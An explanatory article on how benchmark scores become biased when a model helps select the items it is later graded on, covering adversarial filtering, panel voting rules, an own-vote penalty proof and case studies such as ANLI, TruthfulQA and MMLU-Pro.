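# When a model helps choose the hard questions of a benchmark and is then scored on it

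## How does a model end up choosing the questions it is graded on?

A benchmark is a fixed collection of questions or tasks that researchers use to measure what an AI model can do. Each question or task is called an item and has an answer key, the answer that the benchmark counts as correct. To score a model, researchers run it on every item and compare its answers with the keys. The share that match is the model's accuracy, so a model that matches the key on 170 of 200 items has an accuracy of 85 percent. Developers publish these figures when they release a model, and safety researchers and policymakers use them to judge what the model can do.

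A benchmark's answer key can be wrong. In *Do Large Language Model Benchmarks Test Reliability?*, Vendrow, Vendrow and colleagues (2025) revised samples from fifteen older benchmarks. In one school arithmetic problem they found, there are 14 bags with equal numbers of cookies, and 28 cookies and 86 candies in total. The question is how many bags of cookies there are. The answer key says 2, so a model that correctly answers 14 loses the point.

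### Why builders go looking for hard items

Vendrow and colleagues describe the usual life cycle of a benchmark. Models score below 50 percent when it is new, scores climb until they level off at around 90 to 95 percent, and the field moves on to something harder. Researchers call a benchmark saturated once scores have leveled off like this. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) defines saturation as the point where the top models score close to the benchmark's ceiling and are no longer statistically distinguishable. By the paper's index, 29 of 60 language benchmarks showed high or very high saturation.

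On a benchmark of 400 items, a model that gets 95 percent right has a standard error (the typical size of chance variation) of about 1.1 points. A rival at 96 percent may be better, or it may have been lucky on four items. When scores are this high, both models answer almost all the items correctly, and those items don't help tell them apart.

The best-known test to become too easy for leading models is Massive Multitask Language Understanding (MMLU), a set of exam questions from 57 subjects that was the standard general test for some years. Several leading models have passed 90 percent on it, and the developers of GPT-5.6 and Claude Opus 5 report no MMLU score, according to *Benchmark-Based Comparative Assessment of Publicly Benchmarked Indian Foundation Models* (2026).

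The field has mainly responded by building harder benchmarks or continually updating old ones, as *Evaluating Model Capabilities After Benchmark Saturation* (2026) notes, but the time and cost of writing and verifying tasks make it hard to keep pace. People also have difficulty guessing which questions a model will get wrong, and the easy way to find out is to run a model on them.

A selecting model is one whose outputs help decide which items go into a benchmark or which answer keys people recheck. The items that remain after the selection are the kept set. When researchers score the selecting model on the kept set, the score reflects the model's role in the selection as well as its ability. This can bias the score down or up, depending on what the benchmark's builders do with the items the model picks out.

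### Where the model comes in

In the simplest arrangement, benchmark builders use a model as a filter, running it on existing questions and discarding the ones it answers correctly. *EvoBench* (2026), a benchmark for environmental modelling, does this in rounds, keeping the cases on which even the best model does poorly and retiring those that a model has solved. It also keeps a case only if several models fail it, on the grounds that a failure by one model alone reflects that model rather than the case.

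People can also write new items while a model answers each draft, and submit the ones it gets wrong. As they do this, they can learn what kinds of questions the model tends to miss. *Adversarially Constructed Evaluation Sets Are More Challenging, but May Not Be Fair* (Phang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) describes an early example, ANLI, which tests natural language inference (deciding whether one sentence follows from another). Its crowdworkers saw immediately whether the model had answered correctly, and had an incentive to make it fail.

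*Humanity's Last Exam*, a benchmark of 2,500 expert-level questions, was built in a similar way, but its question writers were mostly academics and other researchers. Phan, Gatti and colleagues (2025) recruited nearly 1,000 contributors, offered $500,000 in prizes, and first tried every proposed question on several leading models. They logged over 70,000 attempts, about 13,000 of which produced questions that the models failed and that then went to human reviewers. The organisers say the low scores on the finished exam are "partially by design". Adversarial selection means keeping items because a given model fails them, whether the items already existed or people wrote them for the purpose.

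Other benchmark builders use a model to find errors in the answer key. They list the items on which the model's answer differs from the key and ask people to check those items again. This is like a teacher re-marking only the exam answers that a student thinks were marked unfairly. Choosing items because a model's answer differs from the key, or from another model's answer, is called disagreement sampling. People then decide what the key should be, which is called adjudication.

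A trial run of *IslamicTurathBench* (2026), a test on the Islamic scholarly tradition, flagged 462 items for expert review before release. One reason for flagging an item was a low score from both GPT-5.1 and Gemini-3-Pro. The experts corrected 112 items and left the other 350 unchanged. A clearer case is *How Good Are Frontier Models at Physics?* (Ansari, Sun and colleagues, 2026), in which physicists audited six physics benchmarks. To save the physicists' time, the team showed them only questions from four of the benchmarks on which every attempt by GPT-5.6-Sol had originally been marked wrong; this restriction did not apply to the other two. The team then scored GPT-5.6-Sol and other models on the corrected sets.

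Vendrow and colleagues use a broader criterion, inspecting any question that at least one of several models got wrong. They point out that this still misses a bad question if all the models agree with its answer key.

In some projects the model drafts the label or answer key itself. A person makes the final decision, but starts from the model's suggestion and either accepts or changes it, as when a photo app proposes "golden retriever" and the user taps to confirm.

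Finally, a model can retrieve or write the candidates from which people choose. People then cannot pick anything the model left out. In tests of search systems, the candidates may be documents that the competing systems retrieved. *RPC-Bench* (2026), a test of how well models understand research papers, drew its material from real exchanges between reviewers and authors, which models and people then revised. Two models, GLM and DeepSeek, made about four fifths of the question revisions in the development and test sets, while people made about two thirds of the answer revisions. *RPC-Bench* lists "circularity" among the risks of this approach, and cites human supervision and the use of more than one model as safeguards.

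One benchmark can contain several of these steps. Wang, Ma and colleagues (2024) built *MMLU-Pro* as a harder successor to MMLU. They ran eight small open models on the old questions and dropped the 5,886 that more than four models answered correctly. A panel is a group of selecting models whose results builders combine by a rule like this one. Four of the eight models in this panel came from one model line, Llama-2. A model line is a set of models that share a developer's series or a common base model.

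For questions from some of the new sources, GPT-4-Turbo extracted a short answer from the worked solution as the answer key, and people compared the two. It also wrote extra wrong options, raising the number of choices from four to as many as ten. Gemini 1.5 Pro then checked the options for supposedly wrong ones that might be correct, and experts decided whether the ones it flagged were correct. The published results include scores for GPT-4-Turbo, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Gemma-7B, which was on the panel. Wang and colleagues considered the problem for one of these roles and report that GPT-4-Turbo gained no additional advantage from the options it had written.

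### Double dipping

Statisticians call the general error circular analysis, which means using a result to choose data and then measuring that result on the same data. The best-known account is a 2009 neuroscience paper by Kriegeskorte, Simmons and colleagues. *Circular analysis in systems neuroscience* calls the error "double dipping" and defines it as "the use of the same data set for selection and selective analysis".

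Their main demonstration used functional magnetic resonance imaging (fMRI), which records activity in many small cubes of brain tissue called voxels. Volunteers looked at pictures of objects and judged either whether each object was animate or whether it was pleasant. The researchers wanted to know whether activity in one brain region revealed which judgement a person was making. They first used all the scans to pick out the voxels that responded differently between conditions. Then they trained a classifier on half the scans and tested it on the other half.

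The classifier identified the judgement with over 90 percent accuracy, but the same procedure did about as well on random numbers. The test half had already been used to help choose the voxels, so it was not an independent test.

With voxels chosen from separate data, accuracy on both the random numbers and the judgement fell to chance. Accuracy on the category of object the person was looking at dropped to about 75 percent, which was still above chance. The judgement finding was therefore an artefact of the selection, while the category finding was real but inflated. A reader could not have distinguished the two from the original analysis.

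Kriegeskorte and colleagues reviewed the 134 fMRI papers that five leading journals published in 2008 and found at least one such analysis in 57 of them. They did not conclude that those papers' main claims were wrong, since the distortion may often have been small and they could not measure it.

Choosing benchmark items in this way closely parallels choosing voxels. *Which population does a benchmark ranking describe?* (Li, 2026) makes this comparison directly, calling the scoring of models on items chosen with those models' outputs "a form of circular analysis". The benchmark case is harder to repair, however. In the brain scans, noise caused the damage, so a fresh set of scans was enough to remove it. A language model's answers also vary by chance from run to run, but the model has stable weaknesses too. If builders keep the items it fails and then run it again, the effect of chance evens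 out, but the items still lean towards whatever that model handles badly. Li found a smaller but measurable loss of this kind on answers that had played no part in the selection.

### Why this is not contamination

Selection bias can occur without contamination, which *Meta-Benchmarks for Financial-Services LLM Evaluation* (2026) describes as benchmark examples appearing in the text used to train models. A contaminated model may score well because it has memorised the answers. But suppose a developer finishes training a model in January, and in June a group of professors writes new questions, tries them on the model and keeps the ones it misses. The model cannot have trained on those questions, but its score on them is still biased.

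The usual defences against contamination therefore do not prevent this problem. Searching the training data for leaked questions would find nothing. Keeping the test set private stops leaks, but a private set that went through the same filter has the same selection bias. Monthly updates with new questions help only if no model helped select them. Contamination and adversarial selection can also occur together, and may then offset each other, since leaked answers raise a score and adversarial selection lowers it.

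Researchers have not settled on terms for this problem. *AutoBaxBuilder* (2025), which uses models to generate tests of code security, classifies the possible advantage of the models that generated the tests as "contamination". *The Evaluation Trap* (2026) distinguishes circularity from contamination, but uses "circularity" more broadly, for a feedback loop in which tests gradually change what researchers understand by a capability.

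### Which way the bias runs

Kriegeskorte and colleagues observed that selection tends to make results look more consistent with the selection criterion. For benchmarks, this gives a decent first guess at whether a model's score will rise or fall. When builders keep items because a model fails them, the criterion is failure, so that model's score goes down. When experts recheck only the answer keys that a model's answers contradict, they can fix errors that lowered its score but not errors that raised it, so its score can go up. A model's score can also go up when it decides which candidate items people see, if the ones it would have got wrong never reach them.

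When a model writes the questions it is graded on, the test can favour that model. *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves* (Xu, Agrawal and colleagues, 2025) found this bias, mainly in machine translation. It was strong enough for each model to rank itself first, although some of it came from letting the model grade the answers as well. *AutoBaxBuilder* looked for the same effect in code security. It had entirely different models write a second set of test scenarios, used models that had written neither set as a control, and found no systematic advantage for the models that wrote the scenarios.

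*AutoCodeBench* (2025), a programming benchmark made with DeepSeek models, tracked scores on 3,600 problems through each stage of construction. Filtering out simple problems hurt a smaller model from another developer more than it hurt the DeepSeek models. A later stage, in which DeepSeek-R1 acted as critic, helped DeepSeek-R1, but it helped o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro more than it helped DeepSeek-V3, which had generated the code. The builders suspect a slight overall bias towards DeepSeek. Knowing which model helped build a benchmark is not enough to predict which models benefit, because the effect changed from one stage to the next and the models that did the work did not always gain the most.

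## Why does keeping the questions a model fails lower its own score?

Suppose models A and B perform equally well on a set of 1,000 items, each answering 800 correctly. Both answer the same 700 correctly and both fail the same 100. Of the remaining 200, only A fails 100 and only B fails the other 100.

A builder who wants a harder test runs A on all 1,000 items and keeps the 200 that A fails. A necessarily scores 0 percent on those 200. B passes the 100 that only A failed, so it scores 50 percent. If the builder had used B to select the items, the scores would have been reversed.

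Only part of A's drop is bias. B took no part in the selection, yet its score also fell, from 80 to 50 percent, because A's failures include the 100 items that both models fail. Those items may be hard, or their answer keys may be wrong. If the two models' failures were independent, B would still pass about 80 percent of the kept set, and the test would be hard only for A. In the example, 30 points of A's drop come from items that B also fails, and the other 50 come from A's role as the selecting model.

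The builder could also use both models to choose the items. If the builder keeps the 300 items that at least one model fails, each model passes 100 of them and scores 33 percent. If the builder keeps only the 200 items on which the models disagree, each still passes 100 and scores 50 percent.

| Items kept | Number of items | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All items | 1,000 | 80% | 80% |
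| Items A fails | 200 | 0% | 50% |
| Items B fails | 200 | 50% | 0% |
| Items at least one fails | 300 | 33% | 33% |
| Items on which they disagree | 200 | 50% | 50% |

Using A and B in the same way to choose questions doesn't change which model is ahead or by how many correct answers. The builder removes only questions that both models pass or both fail, so a model that leads by 20 correct answers on the full set still leads by 20 on the kept set, although the lead is larger as a percentage.

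Comparing A and B with a third model is less fair. Suppose model C also answers 800 items correctly, and shares 100 failures with A and 100 with B. On the 300 items that A or B fails, C scores between 33 and 67 percent, depending on how many items all three fail. At worst it ties with A and B, although it is no better than they are.

### One vote on a panel

A panel member usually passes some of the kept items. Li proves that a member still cannot gain from its own vote if builders drop the items that many members pass.

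The proof compares two panels of models that are identical except that the first includes model M and the second has an outside model U in its place. MMLU-Pro, for example, dropped a question if more than four of eight models answered it correctly. If three or fewer of the other seven models answer a question correctly, it is kept whatever the eighth model answers. If five or more do, it is removed. The eighth model matters only when exactly four of the others are correct. Its correct answer then makes five and removes the question, while a wrong answer keeps it.

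Replacing M with U therefore changes the decision on an item only if the other members leave it at this threshold and M and U get different results on it. M must have failed every item that stays only when M votes, and passed every item that stays only when U votes, because M's correct answer would have removed it.

The rest is counting. Let h be the number of items kept when M votes. Replacing M with U takes out e of them and brings in l new ones. Let S be M's score on the items kept when M votes, and S′ its score on the items kept when U votes instead. Finally, let a be M's average score on the items that leave and b its average on the items that come in. M's correct answers on the original set must add up:

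h × S = (h − e + l) × S′ + e × a − l × b

Subtracting both sides from h × S′ and dividing by h gives Li's general identity:

S′ − S = [e × (S′ − a) + l × (b − S′)] / h

If the answers that voted are also the answers that count for the score, M failed all the items that leave and passed all the items that come in. So a is 0 and b is 1, and the identity becomes:

S′ − S = [e × S′ + l × (1 − S′)] / h

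A score lies between 0 and 1, so nothing on the right can be negative. M therefore scores at least as well when U votes in its place as when M votes itself. The difference, S′ − S, is the own-vote penalty, which is the number of points a panel member loses because it, rather than an outside model, took part in the selection.

Suppose the kept set has 200 items and M passes 60 of them, or 30 percent. Replacing M with U removes ten items that M failed and adds ten that M passed. M now passes 70 of the 200, or 35 percent, so its own-vote penalty is 5 points. The opening example is the extreme case, a panel with one member. Replacing A with B there removes 100 items and adds 100 others, and A's penalty is 50 points.

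The proof holds for any number of members, any threshold and any pool of items. It shows the direction of the effect but not its size, which Li measured at several points for panels of eight. It also applies to U, whose score can only fall or stay the same when U joins the panel. Replacing M with U therefore shifts the comparison in M's favour or leaves it unchanged, even though neither model has changed.

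The proof requires a rule under which one more correct answer can remove an item but never add one. If builders kept the items that most members pass, perhaps because they suspected errors in the rest, the signs would reverse and a member's vote could not lower its score. If they kept the items on which members disagree, the effect would have no fixed direction, because a correct answer from M can add one item and remove another.

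### Scoring other answers

Researchers often later score different answers from those counted in the vote. They may run the model again, phrase the prompt differently or test a related model. The general identity still holds, but a and b can then take any value between 0 and 1.

In the earlier example, replacing M on the panel removes ten items and adds ten others. Suppose researchers score M's answers to a differently worded prompt. If M passes three of the removed items and seven of the added ones, it gains four correct answers from the replacement, so the penalty is 2 points. If it passes six of the removed items and four of the added ones, it loses two correct answers, which means its vote had raised its score by 1 point.

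The penalty stays positive when the new answers tend to be right and wrong on the same questions as M's votes. This is expected when M itself gives the new answers, because its weaknesses are stable. When a related model gives them, the result depends on how many weaknesses it shares with M.

### Tests that people wrote to fool a model

Published results showed the effect well before Li's proof. In *Adversarial NLI*, Nie, Williams and colleagues (2019) describe how they built ANLI, the inference test mentioned earlier. They gave crowdworkers a short passage and asked for a statement that was definitely correct given the passage, definitely incorrect, or neither. A model then classified the statement, and the worker saw the probability it gave to each label. If the model chose the correct label, the worker wrote another statement, with up to five tries in the first round and ten in later rounds.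 Other people checked the statements that fooled the model, and only those they confirmed could enter the test set.

Nie and colleagues collected statements in three rounds. In round 1, the selecting model was a version of BERT, a language model from Google, that they had trained on two standard datasets for the task, SNLI and MNLI. In rounds 2 and 3, they used RoBERTa, a stronger model from Facebook, and added the statements from earlier rounds to its training data. They trained several copies of RoBERTa from different random starting points and picked one at random each time a worker submitted a statement.

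BERT got every item in the round 1 test set wrong. RoBERTa, trained on the same two datasets, got 47.6 percent right. On ordinary SNLI questions the two models were 1.3 points apart.

| Model, trained on SNLI and MNLI | SNLI test | Round 1 (BERT selected) | Round 2 (RoBERTa selected) | Round 3 (RoBERTa selected) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 91.3% | 0.0% | 28.9% | 28.8% |
| RoBERTa | 92.6% | 47.6% | 25.4% | 22.1% |

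In rounds 2 and 3, RoBERTa does worse than BERT, although it is the better model on SNLI. The RoBERTa in the table has the same base model as the copies that helped select the items, but it is a different version, trained on less data. The 3.5-point gap in round 2 could be chance on a test of 1,000 items, but the 6.7-point gap in round 3 is much harder to explain that way. Guessing would score 33 percent, and both models score below that in every adversarial round, except for RoBERTa in round 1.

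The copies of RoBERTa that selected the statements scored 19.3 percent on round 2 and 20.4 percent on round 3. They scored above zero because a statement had to fool only the copy in use at the time.

When Nie and colleagues trained both models on all the available data, the differences shrank but the pattern remained. RoBERTa led BERT by 16.4 points on round 1, where BERT had selected the questions, but by less than one point on each of the other rounds. XLNet, which had not selected any questions, trailed RoBERTa by 6.2 points on round 1 and beat it by 1.8 and 3.9 points on rounds 2 and 3. Nie and colleagues concluded that the three models have different weaknesses, perhaps because their developers trained them on different text.

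These comparisons do not isolate the effect of selection, since the rounds also differ in their passages and in how much the selecting model had learned. Phang and colleagues later tested a wider range of models on ANLI. Most scored at about the level of guessing on rounds 2 and 3, but RoBERTa scored markedly below it. They were cautious about this result because the models they examined included only two of those used to select questions for ANLI and a similar reading test.

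That reading test is AdversarialQA, which Bartolo, Roberts and colleagues (2020) introduced in *Beat the AI*. It allows a closer comparison because they ran the same writing task separately with three selecting models, BiDAF (an older reading system), BERT and RoBERTa. A worker read a Wikipedia passage, wrote a question about it and highlighted the answer in the text. If the model's answer overlapped enough with the worker's, the model won and the worker tried again. Workers beat BiDAF on 59 percent of attempts, BERT on 47 percent and RoBERTa on 44 percent. Each model ended up with its own test set of 1,000 questions. Bartolo and colleagues later discarded questions from these sets that other people could not answer.

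Each model that helped choose the questions scored zero on its own set by exact match, the share of answers identical to the key. On SQuAD, the ordinary reading test they had trained on, BiDAF scored 65.5 percent, BERT 82.7 and RoBERTa 86.9. The zeros on the adversarial sets therefore cannot be used to tell which of the three is best at reading comprehension.

Neither BERT nor RoBERTa helped select the questions that people wrote against BiDAF, so that set provides a baseline for comparing the two. Bartolo and colleagues trained fresh copies of both models on SQuAD and averaged ten runs of each. Unlike the original models, these copies don't score exactly zero on the sets written against them. RoBERTa led BERT by 2.5 points on the BiDAF set and by 6.9 points on the set written against BERT, but trailed by 1.2 points on the set written against RoBERTa. Compared with the other model, each did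 worse on the questions written to fool its own type than on the BiDAF set.

The last of these gaps is small, but it is in the same direction after training on all the data, when BERT scored 43.0 percent on the RoBERTa set and RoBERTa scored 41.6. With the same training, RoBERTa scored 59.8 percent on the questions that BiDAF had failed, compared with 62.6 percent for people without special expertise.

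### Filtered and unfiltered questions in TruthfulQA

*TruthfulQA* (Lin, Hilton and Evans, 2021), a benchmark that tests whether a model repeats common misconceptions, includes both kinds of question. One question is "What happens if you crack your knuckles a lot?" GPT-3 answered that you may develop arthritis, but the correct answer is that nothing in particular happens.

Lin and colleagues wrote questions that they expected some people to answer falsely and tested them on the largest version of GPT-3. They dropped the questions that it consistently answered correctly, which left 437 "filtered" questions. They then used this experience to write 380 more, which they did not test on the model. The benchmark contains all 817 questions.

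They graded each answer from 0 to 1 for truth and reported average scores for the whole benchmark and for the unfiltered questions alone. The scores for the filtered questions can be worked out from these by subtraction.

| Model | Filtered questions | Unfiltered questions |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3, 350 million parameters | 0.29 | 0.38 |
| GPT-3, 1.3 billion | 0.30 | 0.32 |
| GPT-3, 6.7 billion | 0.22 | 0.26 |
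| GPT-3, 175 billion (selecting model) | 0.14 | 0.28 |
| The same model, told to be truthful | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| GPT-J, 6 billion | 0.24 | 0.29 |

The selecting model scores half as well on the filtered questions as on the unfiltered ones, the largest gap in the table. It still gets some filtered questions right because questions it answered correctly only some of the time could stay in the set. Its gap almost disappears with a different prompt that encourages truthful answers. The filtering did not use answers to that prompt, and the model's failures under the original prompt poorly predict its failures under the new one.

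The smallest GPT-3 model wasn't used to select questions, but it also scored 0.09 lower on the filtered ones, so some of the selecting model's loss may come from differences between the two groups of questions. Lin and colleagues wrote the unfiltered questions after learning what fools GPT-3, which could make the measured gap too small.

The filtering affects the evidence for the paper's best-known finding, that larger models were less truthful. The largest GPT-3 model scores lower than the 6.7-billion-parameter version on the whole benchmark (0.21 against 0.24) but higher on the unfiltered questions (0.28 against 0.26). The broader trend does not depend on the filter, because both models still score lower than the two smallest GPT-3 models on the unfiltered questions. Lin and colleagues also found a similar decline in the GPT-Neo/J models, which they had not used for filtering.

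### Is a test made of failures a valid test?

In *What Will it Take to Fix Benchmarking in Natural Language Understanding?*, Bowman and Dahl (2021) argue that collecting examples that current models fail is "neither necessary nor sufficient" for a useful benchmark. They consider a benchmark valid only if a clearly higher score is strong evidence that a system is better at the task. The set of A's failures does not meet this standard, because B scores 50 points higher on it but is no better than A at the task. Bowman and Dahl also note that anyone could test any imperfect model only on examples it gets wrong.

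Bowman and Dahl worry that such tests reward models for being different without being better. A model D might answer only 600 of the 1,000 items correctly, but get 120 of A's 200 failures right. It would then score 60 percent on A's failures and beat both A and B, although it is 20 points worse than either on the full set. Bowman and Dahl suggest that a developer could seek this advantage by avoiding the text that the selecting model learned from, so that the new model fails different questions.

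They also object that the filter can remove whole skills from the test. If model A handles negation well, few questions about negation remain, and a later model that handles it badly loses almost no points.

They instead recommend an ordinary test with better, carefully labeled questions that are either much harder or much more numerous. By their estimate, detecting an improvement from 98 to 98.1 percent takes about a hundred times as many questions as detecting one from 80 to 81 percent. A test of 500,000 questions with ten labels each would cost over a million dollars, even on optimistic assumptions.

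Bowman and Dahl's main example of the approach was Dynabench, an online platform where people write examples to fool current models, in successive rounds. Kiela, Bartolo and colleagues (2021) presented the platform in *Dynabench*, published the same month as Bowman and Dahl's paper. It addresses much the same objections, though it does not cite Bowman and Dahl.

Kiela and colleagues' first objection is about what a test is for. They consider a model's average performance much less interesting than its worst-case performance, which matters when people rely on a system for something critical. On this view, a test can concentrate on failures without being flawed. That is a fair answer if the aim is to find out how a model fails, but it does not help someone who wants to know which of two models is better, because the two models' worst cases are different items.

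One proposed remedy for lost skills is to test every model on all earlier rounds as well as on good fixed tests. Its proponents compare discarding old rounds to deleting old software tests because you have written new ones. The remedy answers the objection as long as people who publish scores also report results on the ordinary tests.

"Dynabench: Rethinking Benchmarking in NLP" accepts that a test may depend too heavily on the selecting model, and suggests using several models with different designs, as its own language inference task did in the fourth round. It adds that ANLI's results do not differ dramatically between models, so the problem may not be serious yet. ANLI's results fit that description reasonably well in the later rounds after training, but not in round 1. Using more selecting models does make a test less dependent on any one of them, but if they vote by a threshold rule,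 Li's proof applies to each one, and a model from outside the group has no own-vote penalty.

When asked how the method can account for future models, which did not help select the questions, Kiela and colleagues reply, "Obviously, we can't", and call the criticism very valid. They hope that a varied group of good models will represent future models reasonably well, but they say there is no guarantee.

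Phang and colleagues used 18 models in turn to select questions and found that keeping the questions a model's own base failed never improved that model's rank and usually lowered it. They still think adversarial tests can be useful, but advise against using the selecting model to measure how hard the finished test is.

The two sides come closest to agreeing on measuring how hard it is to find a model's failures. Bowman and Dahl would accept contests that compare this difficulty across several systems, provided the failures are valid. Kiela and colleagues report a similar measurement, the share of all submitted examples that fooled the model and that other people confirmed. It ranged from 33 percent for language inference to 44 percent for hate speech. This rate also counts the examples the model got right, which are missing from a benchmark that keeps only failures. A and B would again come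 out equal, with 200 failures in 1,000 items each. A fair contest would need equally skilled people to put the same effort into fooling each model, and Kiela and colleagues warn that their rates are not necessarily comparable between tasks.

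## How large is the penalty, and which other models does it reach?

An own-vote penalty of a tenth of a point would hardly matter, but five points could move a model several places down a ranking. To measure the penalty, Li replayed the selection on archived results, which record whether each model passed each item. With these records, anyone can choose a panel, apply a selection rule and see which items stay, without running the models again.

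The records came from two benchmarks, BigCodeBench and MMLU. BigCodeBench has 1,140 programming tasks and results for more than 120 models. Hugging Face's *Announcing BigCodeBench-Hard, and More* gives the selection rules for a harder version. A task qualifies if fewer than half of the models on the leaderboard solve it, it needs more than two software libraries, and its solution is longer than average. Li applied the first of these rules. For MMLU, Li used results for 75 models and MMLU-Pro's rule of dropping a question that more than half the panel answers correctly.

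Li drew 100 random panels at each size, from 4 to 96 members on BigCodeBench and from 4 to 64 on MMLU. Li then swapped members for outside models, as in the proof, and compared the scores.

On BigCodeBench, members of eight-model panels lost 4.07 points on average (95 percent interval 3.71 to 4.37), and members of 96-model panels lost 0.39. On MMLU, the loss was 6.48 points with eight members and 1.03 with 64. For scale, Gemma-7B, a member of the real MMLU-Pro panel, scored 33.7 percent in Wang and colleagues' published results, and five models were ahead of it by less than 4 points.

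The penalty shrinks as the panel grows because fewer items sit exactly at the threshold, where a single vote decides. On a panel of eight, the other seven models can give anywhere from zero to seven correct answers to an item, so there are eight possible totals. On a panel of 96, there are 96. If items were spread evenly over the totals, one vote would decide an eighth of the items on the small panel and about one percent on the large one, and doubling the panel would halve the penalty.

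On BigCodeBench, the penalty was nearly inversely proportional to the number of panel members, and the product of the two stayed between 32 and 38 at every panel size. On MMLU, the penalty fell more slowly, so the product rose from 39 with four members to 66 with 32 or 64.

Larger random panels also contain more models from the same line. With 64 members, the loss on MMLU was about 1.7 points when Li replaced a member together with its relatives on the panel, compared with 1.03 when only the member was replaced. Across panel sizes, relatives added 0.25 to 1.26 points to the loss on MMLU and 0.09 to 0.25 on BigCodeBench. The member's own loss shrank as panels grew, but this extra loss did not shrink with it.

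Benchmark builders don't choose their panels at random, so these averages are only a rough guide to any one benchmark. A random draw would rarely produce a panel like MMLU-Pro's, which has four models from one line.

### Answers that did not vote

All of these figures score the same answers that voted. For other answers, the proof does not guarantee a loss.

BigCodeBench allows a test of this because it has two prompt formats. The Complete format describes the task in detail inside the code, while the Instruct format is a shorter request in ordinary language. Li let panels of eight models vote using their Complete answers, then scored their Instruct answers. Members lost 1.24 points, compared with 4.05 points when they were scored on the same answers used for voting. The scores of ten models on neither panel hardly changed on the same sets of tasks, and subtracting their change from the members'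 loss leaves 1.22 points.

The loss on the other format stayed between 31 and 34 percent of the loss on the answers used in the vote, for panels of 4 to 64 members and with the two formats swapped.

About a third of the penalty comes from weaknesses that a model shows under both prompts. The rest comes from the wording of the prompt or from chance, and the archive has only one run per model and format, which is too few to separate the two. A second run with the original prompt would remove only the part due to chance, so the loss would probably be between 1.2 and 4.1 points for a panel of eight.

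### Relatives that never voted

A model can also lose points because its relatives were on the panel. Li tested this on BigCodeBench for seven model lines, again using Complete answers as votes and scoring Instruct answers. The first panel had eight models, four from one line and four from other lines. The comparison panel kept one of the four from the same line and replaced the other three with models from new lines that had similar pass rates. Li then scored models from the line that had four members on the first panel, using only models that were on neither panel.

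Relative to models of similar ability from lines whose seats had not changed, these models scored 0.66 points lower when their line held four seats than when it held one (95 percent interval 0.51 to 0.80). The penalty was clear for six of the seven lines, ranging from 0.33 to just under 1 point. Mistral's penalty of 0.40 points could have been chance. Li had decided beforehand to call any penalty below one point small.

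The experiment compares four seats with one, so it does not measure the full penalty for having relatives on a panel. Spreading the seats also shifted some of the loss to the lines that gained a seat. In six of the seven comparisons, their models scored 0.05 to 0.26 points lower than similar models from lines that gained none.

*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) suggests why models related to the selecting model share its loss. It measures how often two models choose the same wrong answer when both are wrong. They do so considerably more often if they have the same developer or base architecture, and also if both are accurate. The effect of selection depends on whether two models fail the same items, even if their wrong answers differ, but the results were similar with other measures of agreement. Strong models may therefore share some of a strong selecting model's losses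 even when they are unrelated to it.

### The questions that MMLU-Pro kept

MMLU-Pro can be used to study a panel that benchmark builders actually used. Li matched question text and found 6,580 of MMLU's 14,042 questions in MMLU-Pro. Archived MMLU results exist for five of the eight panel members: Llama-2-7b, Llama-2-13b, Mistral-7B, Gemma-7B and Yi-6B. These results come from different runs than those that produced the panel's votes, and the votes are not available.

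Li compared each of the five panel models with outside models that had about the same accuracy on all the questions. On the kept questions, the panel models scored an average of 1.68 points lower (95 percent interval 1.39 to 1.97). Li repeated the calculation for 53,130 groups of five models that had not been on the panel, and none had a shortfall that large.

The change in score varies widely between models. Llama-2-13b lost 5.36 points and Llama-2-7b lost 2.02, while Mistral-7B and Gemma-7B lost about one point each. Yi-6B gained 1.06 points, even though it and its chat version held two of the eight votes. The four models other than Llama-2-13b lost about 0.8 points on average.

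The evidence is weaker for MMLU-Pro's finished questions, which have extra answer options. The six panel members with results on these questions had an average shortfall of 1.57 points, but 687 of 5,005 comparison groups, or about 14 percent, did at least as badly without having been on the panel.

Li also checked whether the selection changed which of two models is ahead. Among the five panel members and 70 outside models, 261 of 2,775 pairs were in a different order on the kept questions than on all questions, compared with 16 to 39 pairs for random sets of the same size and mix of subjects. Most of the changes were between models that were close to guessing on the kept questions. The 31 outside models with less than 40 percent on all questions scored between 24 and 27 percent on the kept ones, where guessing gives 25. Among models that scored at least 30 percent on the kept questions,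 7 of 595 pairs changed order, no more than in random sets.

The kept questions are harder than a random set, and difficulty alone could lower weak models' scores to chance. Li therefore drew further random sets that matched the kept questions in subject, estimated difficulty and the letter of the correct answer.

| Pairs of models | Number of pairs | Changed order on kept questions | Changed order in matched sets |
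|---|---|---|---|
| Two outside models | 1,191 | 113 | 46–63 |
| Two outside models, both at 30% or more on kept questions | 241 | 3 | 1–5 |
| One outside model and one Llama-2-7b descendant | 770 | 315 | 34–44 |

Llama-2 descendants, which other developers built by training Llama-2 further, also stand out in a stricter test. Li added 79 descendants of the panel members, counted only reversals too large to be chance, and found 36 among 11,781 pairs. In all 36, the model that fell behind descended from Llama-2-7b or Llama-2-13b, whose line had half the panel's votes.

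This would be expected if the panel had penalised a whole line, but the archived data can't show that it did. Experts removed more questions after the filter, and the published benchmark does not record which step removed which question. By Li's matching, 7,462 questions are missing. The filter dropped only 5,886 of them, so the others must have been removed in review or reworded. The matched sets were also up to about two points easier than the kept questions, and the two may differ in content or in how well they separate strong models from weak ones. Li therefore does not attribute the remaining difference to the panel.

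BigCodeBench-Hard shows no comparable effect. Of 11,628 pairs of models, 935 were in a different order on the hard tasks than on the full benchmark, which is within the range of 615 to 975 for random sets of the same size. Every reversal was small enough to be due to chance. The panel used to choose the hard tasks consisted of every model that Hugging Face had on the leaderboard, so each one had little influence on the selection.

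### AFLite and models with a shared base

Some of these patterns had already appeared in 2021, when Phang and colleagues filtered four datasets with 18 language models. The models were small by today's standards, with 45 million to 1.5 billion parameters, but the experiment is still useful because it systematically varied the selecting model and kept everything else the same.

The filter was AFLite, which Sakaguchi and colleagues introduced in 2020 for a commonsense test called Winogrande. It removes examples whose answers a model can predict from superficial patterns. Such patterns are common. In *Adversarial Filters of Dataset Biases*, Le Bras, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2020) trained a RoBERTa model on only the second sentence of each pair in the inference dataset SNLI, and it still picked the right answer out of three 72 percent of the time.

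AFLite works in rounds:

1. Train the selecting model on a small part of the training data, and use it to turn every other example into a list of numbers that represents the text.
2. Split these examples at random into two parts. Train a simple classifier on one part to predict the right answer from the numbers alone, and use it to predict the answers in the other part. Do this 64 times with different splits.
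3. Work out a predictability score for each example, which is the share of its predictions that were correct.
4. Remove the examples with the highest scores, as long as they are at least 0.75, up to a fixed number per round.
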